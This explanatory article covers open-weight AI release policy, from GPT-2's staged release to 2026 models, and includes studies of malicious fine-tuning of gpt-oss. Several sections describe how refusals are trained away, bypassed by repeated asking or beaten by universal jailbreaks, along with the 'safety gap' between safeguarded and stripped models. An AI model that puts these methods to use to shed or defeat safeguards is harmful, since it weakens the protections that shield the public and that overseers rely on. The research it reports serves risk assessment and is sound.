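# Open-weight AI models and the spread of capabilities first seen in restricted test versions

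## What open weights are and what a restricted test version is

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and others can use it only through an app or a programming interface (API). Since 2019, developers have several times withheld a model or limited it to a few chosen users because tests showed abilities or conduct they considered dangerous. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Open-weight models with similar abilities have tended to appear some months later. In late August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. It had held them back for two weeks because, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*, the model had become better at finding security flaws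 than the company had planned. Much of the dispute over open release is about whether holding a model back achieves anything if a similar open one follows within the year.

The published numbers are mostly weights. A language model is a network of simple connected units, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent how strong the connections are. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's output fits the examples. The model then consists of a set of very large files and a fairly short program to run them.

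People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with everything anyone would need to study and rebuild it, which for a model would include the training code and a description of the training data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

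### What a download allows

A user of a hosted model sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. The developer decides which version answers, what standing instructions it receives before the conversation starts, and whether a filter blocks the request, and can also keep a record of the exchange.

Someone who downloads open weights faces none of these restrictions. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, gives a few ready-made commands that download and start the model. The user can then run it on a private machine without sending records anywhere, replace the standing instructions, and copy the files to anyone else. The user can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new examples, which changes the weights. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) lists the same freedoms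 for Kimi K3, a very large model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026.

Licences do set some limits. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, Z.ai requires a security review of certain businesses that sell access to GLM-5.3 and earn above a set amount. Such a condition binds identifiable companies but does little to stop someone who downloads the files to break the law.

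### Degrees of release

Several arrangements fall between a model that no outsider can use and one that anyone can inspect and modify. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale that distinguishes more kinds of API access but omits Solaiman's level of gradual or staged access. The table combines the two scales.

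| Degree of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Staged or restricted access | Selected people use the model on the developer's terms | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
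| API access with fine-tuning | Also train a variant, on the developer's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and copy the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Open weights with training data and code | Also study how the developer made it, sometimes under limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |

A restricted test version is a model, or a variant of a model with its safeguards switched off, that only the developer, outside evaluators or selected partners can use. It belongs in the first two rows of the table. A staged release moves a model down the table in steps, with a review between them.

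A developer can reverse any step in the first five rows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because the developer cannot undo that step. Theft could also make the weights public without the developer choosing to release them, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

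### What the developer gives up and what others gain

Two OpenAI models show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not have this option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing a copy.

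Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. It also stops seeing how people use the model, so it cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace harm to an account, and it can no longer refuse or ban users. It can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to adopt it, and those with the most reason to avoid the correction will keep the old one. Deleting the files from hosting sites deters casual misusers, as Bengio and colleagues note, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

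Closed models are not secure either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the non-profit FAR.AI had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject. xAI and Google can still patch both models.

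Open weights also have large benefits, several of which are impossible to get any other way. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending confidential data to a supplier. A business that builds on one doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change or discontinue it. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phones without a signal.

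Lower cost is another attraction of open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared prices on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The saving is not automatic. Mozilla found that open models reach production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint in its survey of 1,411 developers, raised by 27% of them, was the cost of infrastructure.

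Safety researchers also need published weights, which an API does not provide, to study what happens inside a model when it answers or how easily its refusals can be removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems when they look for flaws or respond to an attack. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an obvious interest in open release, but the framework is as blunt about the losses as the independent sources are and states that nobody can close open weights again.

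### Capability, disposition and safeguards

It helps to keep three properties of a model apart:

- *Capability* is what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance.
- *Disposition* is what it tends to do unasked, such as breaking a rule in order to finish a task.
- A *safeguard* is anything that stops a capable model from helping with harm. Some safeguards sit in the weights, chiefly trained refusals. Others sit around the model: filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and checks on who the user is.

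On the day a model's weights are published, its capability and disposition stay the same, because users download the same file that the developer tested. The safeguards change immediately, because those that run outside the model stay on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes a filter with the weights, users can leave it off. AISI still sees some use in such filters, which protect against accidents and unsophisticated misusers and give honest businesses something to build on.

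The model file includes any trained refusals, but they are weak. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. The attacker did not have to write the examples, because the model produced them on request. Such retraining is often unnecessary. When AISI ran its security tests on DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

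The other two properties can also change after publication. Fine-tuning can raise a model's skill in one dangerous area. It can also alter disposition by accident. In published experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data has weakened models' safety training. Tse and colleagues would therefore judge a closed model by what the deployed system does with its instructions, refusals and monitoring in place, and an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of its weights. On their view, an open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

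The same distinction explains why a restricted test version can show more capability than the product later sold, even if their weights are identical. Evaluators who want to measure capability need to test the model without its safeguards, so a developer may switch off its filters for them or supply a variant with less training to refuse, while paying customers get all the safeguards. Tse and colleagues call the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards the safety gap, and cite evidence that it widens as models get larger.

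Testers may also let a model work for longer than most customers would. For one run of a simulated attack on a company network, AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Using all of them costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and few customers would spend that much on a single request. The developer may also keep training the model between the test and the public release, so that some of the behavior seen in testing never reaches the public.

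A test result of this kind is therefore a poor guide to what customers will encounter, but a much better guide to what people would have access to if an equally capable model were released with open weights, because anyone determined enough could put that model in roughly the state the evaluators tested.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

The abilities that led developers to hold models back in 2026 mostly concern computer security. All large programs contain mistakes, and some are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. An exploit is a program or an input that uses such a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Writing an exploit is a separate task from finding the flaw and is often harder, so a model can be good at finding flaws but mediocre at writing exploits. An attack on a real network usually needs a series of exploits or stolen passwords, each of which gives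 access to the next machine.

A patch is a correction to a program. A flaw that an attacker finds before the software's maker knows about it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Many widely used programs are open source, so anyone can see a patch as soon as it enters the public code, and a skilled reader can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Users' machines stay vulnerable until they receive the patch, which may take days or months. This interval is called the patch gap, and it is more dangerous when a model can quickly turn a published patch into a working exploit.

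Defenders need the same skills as attackers, because a company that wants to repair its software has to find the flaws first and may need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of capabilities so intertwined that it is an open question whether a developer can filter one out of the training data and keep the other.

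### The cost of running a large model

Anyone may download the files, but few people own a machine that can run the model at a useful speed, because its weights must fit in the memory of specialised chips called GPUs. Published weights often use one byte per parameter, so a billion parameters take up one gigabyte (GB).

Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, lists 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion, with 104 billion active. Both models use only part of the network for each token. This reduces computation but saves very little memory, since any part may be needed for the next token. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 320 GB and 2,800 GB respectively.

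Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 GB of memory, according to a user's post on Hugging Face. Two chips can hold the smaller model and leave 64 GB for working memory, which is ample for short texts. APXML's *GLM-5.3 Flash* estimates that a text of 8,000 tokens needs about 14 GB, and longer texts need more. The larger model needs fifteen chips, but in practice it uses sixteen because the chips commonly come in servers of eight.

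The cloud company Nebius raised its rental price for a B200 to $8.50 an hour from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the going rate at $9.52 an hour in late November. Multiplying out these rates gives the following.

| | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi K3 |
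|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 320 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Memory at one byte per parameter | 320 GB | 2,800 GB |
| B200 chips | 2 | 16 |
| Rent per hour | $17 to $19 | $136 to $152 |
| Rent for 30 days | about $12,200 to $13,700 | about $98,000 to $110,000 |

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents for B200 chips had risen 120% since January.

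Compression reduces the memory a model needs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in a format that uses about four bits per parameter. That takes roughly 1,400 GB, half of what one byte per parameter would need and close to what one server of eight B200s can hold. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters and would fill 744 GB at one byte each, but Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum. That is a little over two bits per parameter, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which will probably perform somewhat worse.

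Tse and colleagues conclude from the hardware barrier that the danger from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This seems right for anyone who wants to retrain such a model, which takes expertise and a lot of computing power, but it is less convincing for someone who only wants to use one. A criminal group can easily afford $17 an hour to rent the hardware, and, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, one capable team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. Users also don't need to rent whole machines, because hosting companies run open-weight models and charge by the token. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a full run of its simulated network attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company can monitor its customers and turn them away, much as the developer of a closed model can, but each company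 decides for itself whether to do so.

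## 2019 to 2024: from withholding GPT-2 to the test of marginal risk

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny compared with the open-weight models of 2026. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening for several fluent paragraphs. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) but declined to release its weights, training code or data. The company gave researchers a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size.

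OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The company said GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water. Still, propaganda and spam can do harm even when they are badly written, and OpenAI worried that the model would make them cheaper to produce.

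The company called its decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build and publish a similar model, but it hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

In May 2019, OpenAI settled on a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for misuse in between. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the model.

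| Month in 2019 | Version released | Published with it | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release, template agreement for sharing models | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Program for detecting GPT-2's text | 6.91 |

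In a Cornell University survey, people rated how credible they found GPT-2's text. OpenAI cited the small rise in scores, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to publish the largest version.

### What OpenAI saw in nine months

OpenAI staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that the staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that those people had the skill to do it, and that the discussion had declined by mid-May. The paper conceded that state agencies and sophisticated criminal groups would be much harder to observe.

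The partners' tests gave more cause for concern. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and the resulting models produced propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions. OpenAI reported in August that in an earlier Cornell test that used hand-picked samples, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

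No one could reliably filter the text out either. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, but the company thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If machines wrote one post in a hundred and the detector misclassified 5% of both human and machine posts, people would have written about five in six of the posts it flagged.

GPT-2 could be misused, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that it was. The delay may have prevented misuse, the model may have been too clumsy to be useful to criminals, or misuse may have gone undetected. OpenAI published nothing that shows which explanation is correct.

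Others soon built similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, an unfunded undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to researchers.

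Between OpenAI's August and November releases, two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, worked with colleagues to publish the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. The text collection the students had built for the model was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

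OpenAI kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months, and for part of that time only because a student decided not to release one. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once the company had described the model and released smaller versions.

### The argument over the delay

Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* repeated her remark in April 2026. EFF, an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

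Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a fuller case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict access to the most destructive technologies because nothing else protects people from them, but that deception loses most of its power once the public knows it is possible. The best defence against fake text, in his view, was therefore to show everyone how easy it was to make. Withholding GPT-2 also prevented other researchers from checking OpenAI's results and building on them.

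Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He wrote that people rely on written language far more than on photographs, and that large numbers of fake comments could overwhelm an online forum even if every reader knew about the problem. Zelikman also expected a copy of the model to appear within months, but he thought researchers should practice weighing release decisions on a case where a mistake would do little harm.

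Zhang's distinction is still useful, though it supports caution about the models of 2026. He had physical weapons in mind, but an exploit is like them in that it works whether or not the victim knows that exploits exist. Knowing about exploits helps only those who can install a fix.

### Leaked weights and removable refusals

Few developers copied the staged release. Most preferred to test a model, add safeguards and then release it, as The Decoder describes. Stability AI did plan a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman noted.

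In 2023, Meta limited who could have the weights of its first LLaMA large language model, but they leaked. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the LLaMA release to show that such limits are hard to enforce.

Later that year Meta published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, and Kapoor and colleagues estimated the cost at about $6 million. Anyone who downloaded the weights could use the trained models without paying that cost.

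Research published in 2023 had already shown that further training could remove an open model's refusals. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reviewed the evidence and concluded that altering a model took far less money, skill and computing power than training one, and that the difference would probably grow. Someone who wanted to misuse Llama 2 had to pay only for removing its refusals, because Meta had already paid to train it.

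Closed models had a similar weakness, because some developers let customers fine-tune them through an API. NTIA pointed out that these developers could screen their customers' training examples and mix in examples of safe behavior, but neither measure works reliably on a model whose weights are public.

### The marginal-risk framework

By early 2024 the two sides were often talking past each other. For example, critics of open release showed that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and defenders replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues tried to give both sides a common way to assess such claims. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their method doesn't presuppose an answer.

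Their central idea is marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. Estimating it takes six steps. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to automated vulnerability detection (the use of software to find security flaws), using the evidence available in February 2024.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would do what, and with which resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they use a model to find flaws in other people's software.
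2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. They also had good tools. Programs called fuzzers, which feed unusual input to software until something breaks, had been finding flaws for years, and a free toolkit called Metasploit helped automate the work.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders could run the same tools first and fix what they found. They protected systems in layers, so that one flaw would not expose everything, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws.
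4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models. A closed model would not necessarily have been much safer, since its developer can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a security team doing the same.
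5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Language models were already helping defenders to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer and to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also had better access to their own systems than attackers did.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would go on having better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not sharply shift the balance between attack and defence.

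Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this area, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of people without their consent. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone, and there were already documented victims. The method can therefore lead to a conclusion against openness when the evidence supports one.

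They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. One of the six was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which they assessed for its claims about cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues said that none of the incomplete studies, on its own, showed that open models had increased the risk, but they did not call those studies wrong.

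The fourth step is the weakest part of their analysis of vulnerability detection. Criminals rarely publish their methods, and the developer of an open model can't watch for misuse, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence for an open model than for a closed one whose developer keeps records. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that there was too little research to measure the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. They also noted that the method covers only risks that somebody has thought of, and that it can't settle by itself whether a developer should publish a model, because it provides no way to weigh the risk of a release against the benefits.

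### NTIA advises monitoring

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, took 332 public comments and published its answer in July 2024. It based its analysis on marginal risk, which it defined strictly. A risk counted only if it was greater with open weights than with a closed model and greater than with search engines, small models or other existing technology. A risk from future open models also had to add to the risk from those already published.

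NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, or accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. According to NTIA, no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. The agency found the added risk from cyberattacks unclear and thought the biggest near-term effect might be on phishing.

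By contrast, NTIA could already foresee the drawbacks of restrictions. They would hamper outside research on safety, might drive investment and skilled people abroad, and would not affect models published in countries without similar rules. A ban would also have deprived the government of much of the evidence it needed to judge the risk. NTIA's fact sheet of 30 July limited the advice against restriction to "currently available systems".

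NTIA also described when the government should reopen the question. For each risk, the government was to choose indicators to track, set a threshold for each, and plan possible responses. If an indicator reached its threshold, the government should consider intervening. Indicators could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how widely people had adopted a system. NTIA left most of the work of setting thresholds for the government to do later, as part of its monitoring.

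It gave particular weight to closed models as an early warning, since it expected open ones to show similar abilities "within months or years". It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one. Restrictions could be most effective only during that time.

NTIA acknowledged that, under the plan, evidence for a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability was out, because most research used models that developers had already released. The agency also wrote that the US government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

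### How long the verdict lasts

Kapoor and colleagues, like NTIA, found that the added risk of open weights was unproven or, for some uses, low. These findings do not show that open weights are safe, and they apply only to models about as capable as those studied. A model that finds no more flaws than a free fuzzer adds little to what attackers already have. But the same six steps can lead to the opposite answer for a model that finds flaws fuzzers have missed for years and also writes the exploits, because the assumptions in the last step may no longer hold. Anthropic cited abilities of this kind when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

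The judgment of marginal risk also depends on the baseline, as Cornell's credibility scores for GPT-2 show. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million-parameter version that was already public, which made releasing it look harmless. Compared with the 355-million-parameter version, the increase was 0.84 points. A developer that always compares its new model with the last one published can justify each release, even if the increases add up to a large one.

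Comparing a model with the last published one is still the right way to decide whether to withhold it, since withholding it protects nobody if an equally capable model is free to download. Measuring how much risk the whole series of releases has added requires a second comparison, against a fixed baseline. NTIA warned against a cruder form of the mistake of relying on the first comparison alone, saying that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to publish another.

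Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release and later a co-founder of Anthropic, reflected on the episode in 2024. In passages that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because their timing, scale and severity are hard to predict. He added that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. He still supported OpenAI's original recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread.

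Monitoring of this kind works only if someone repeats the measurements as models improve. In November 2026, when the US government was again considering restrictions, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools. They added that even a good comparison at release cannot establish how much harm may follow, because users can fine-tune the model afterwards. They recommended that developers define in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

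## 2025 to mid-2026: testing and hardening a model before its weights are published

Before 2025, developers that published weights usually estimated a model's danger from how often it refused unsafe requests, as Google did for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a refusal rate describes only the model as released, and a determined attacker will retrain the model before using it.

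OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats. It had refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. OpenAI's researchers then trained the refusals away and gave the model extra training in biology, and it did better than human experts, who score about 20%.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that the safety gap also widens with size in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. To know what it is about to publish, a developer therefore has to test what the model could do after other people modify it.

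### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

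The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Among closed models, the researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below High. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what someone might get by tricking the public version. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

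The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it during training for answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser while it answered specialist questions and looked for mistakes in laboratory procedures. They gave it four tests.

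| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from all three |
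| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

TroubleshootingBench was a new test based on 52 procedures that biologists had used themselves and wrote down for it. Nobody could find these procedures online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Both the altered model and the original beat the other open models on the test. The altered model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically to do this.

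SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's summary that the altered model "underperforms" o3 fits the company's own tests better than SecureBio's.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to retrieve a hidden string of text. These were at high-school or college level or had no stated level. The researchers kept a set of professional challenges for the final test and blocked websites that gave away the solutions. They also used five cyber ranges, small simulated networks in which a model has to link several steps into a complete attack.

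The extra training had very little effect. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Without hints, no model, including o3, completed any of the five ranges.

Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped in biology but made no difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused a cybersecurity task, and the browser provided useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

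An attacker can also let a model try the same challenge again and again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with a formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt adds less. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would need about 13 independent attempts to reach a 75% chance of success, but about 173 if α were 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the researchers estimated 367 attempts. They thought this would deter someone attacking a live system, where failed attempts attract attention, but it would not deter a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines.

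OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. When the released version was tested without a browser, another open-weight model performed at or near its level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI published the weights.

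### Whether an attacker could do better

The study assumes that an attacker could not get much more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. That was reasonable in August 2025, because few criminals had comparable training software or a million dollars to spend on computing, and specialised training could not easily fix the general weaknesses that made the model poor at hacking.

The assumption gets weaker with time, because the weights stay available while the tools and methods used with them improve. Wallace and colleagues noted that their cybersecurity training included no real zero-day flaws, and that they had not tried putting back the biology texts OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They also ran the model inside simple software, although other researchers had got better results from programs that help a model keep track of its work and divide that work among several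 copies. Someone who has better software in 2027 can use it with the 2025 weights without retraining the model.

The way developers remove refusals may also hide some of what a model can do. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that existing models trained not to refuse often complied only partly with harmful requests, and that simple versions of this training tend to cause the problem. If OpenAI's altered model had the same fault, it scored lower than an attacker's version would.

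An estimate of how the danger rises with an attacker's money, time and data would be more useful than a single verdict. Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, offered funding for work on this in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. It called the OpenAI study a useful starting point but said that how the risk depends on an attacker's resources was still poorly understood.

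### Whether the comparison lasts

OpenAI also relied on the marginal-risk test from 2024, comparing gpt-oss with models that people could already use. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the researchers gave gpt-oss special training but tested the other open models without it. They therefore probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

The comparison with o3, on the other hand, may have understated the added risk of releasing an open model. It used a version of o3 that never refuses, which assumes that a criminal could trick the public version into answering everything. In practice OpenAI could monitor o3's users and ban them, so an open model that scores a little lower may still be more useful to a criminal.

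SecureBio could not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking among the rival models in the study because both came out after it had finished its analysis. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* called the approach a "moving target" and criticised OpenAI for applying its own rules without outside oversight. It reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability within weeks, with no comparable evaluations.

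New open models of this kind raise the baseline for the next release, though they do not undermine the decision on gpt-oss. A careful developer may then justify its model by comparing it with one that nobody tested properly. Wallace and colleagues recognised that small steps could add up to reach the High threshold, and they advised developers to judge the absolute risk too. They thought even small open models might reach that threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

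### Removing hazardous text before training

If an attacker can train refusals away, a developer could try to keep the model from ever learning the hazardous material. Most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing certain biology texts at this stage would make the model hard to turn dangerous later. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and AISI.

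EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that someone would need to know before moving on to dangerous work, rather than actual weapons knowledge. It reports that the test has about 1,200 questions and comes with some 20,000 scientific papers containing this prerequisite knowledge.

The filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the papers. A simple program then searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed straight through.
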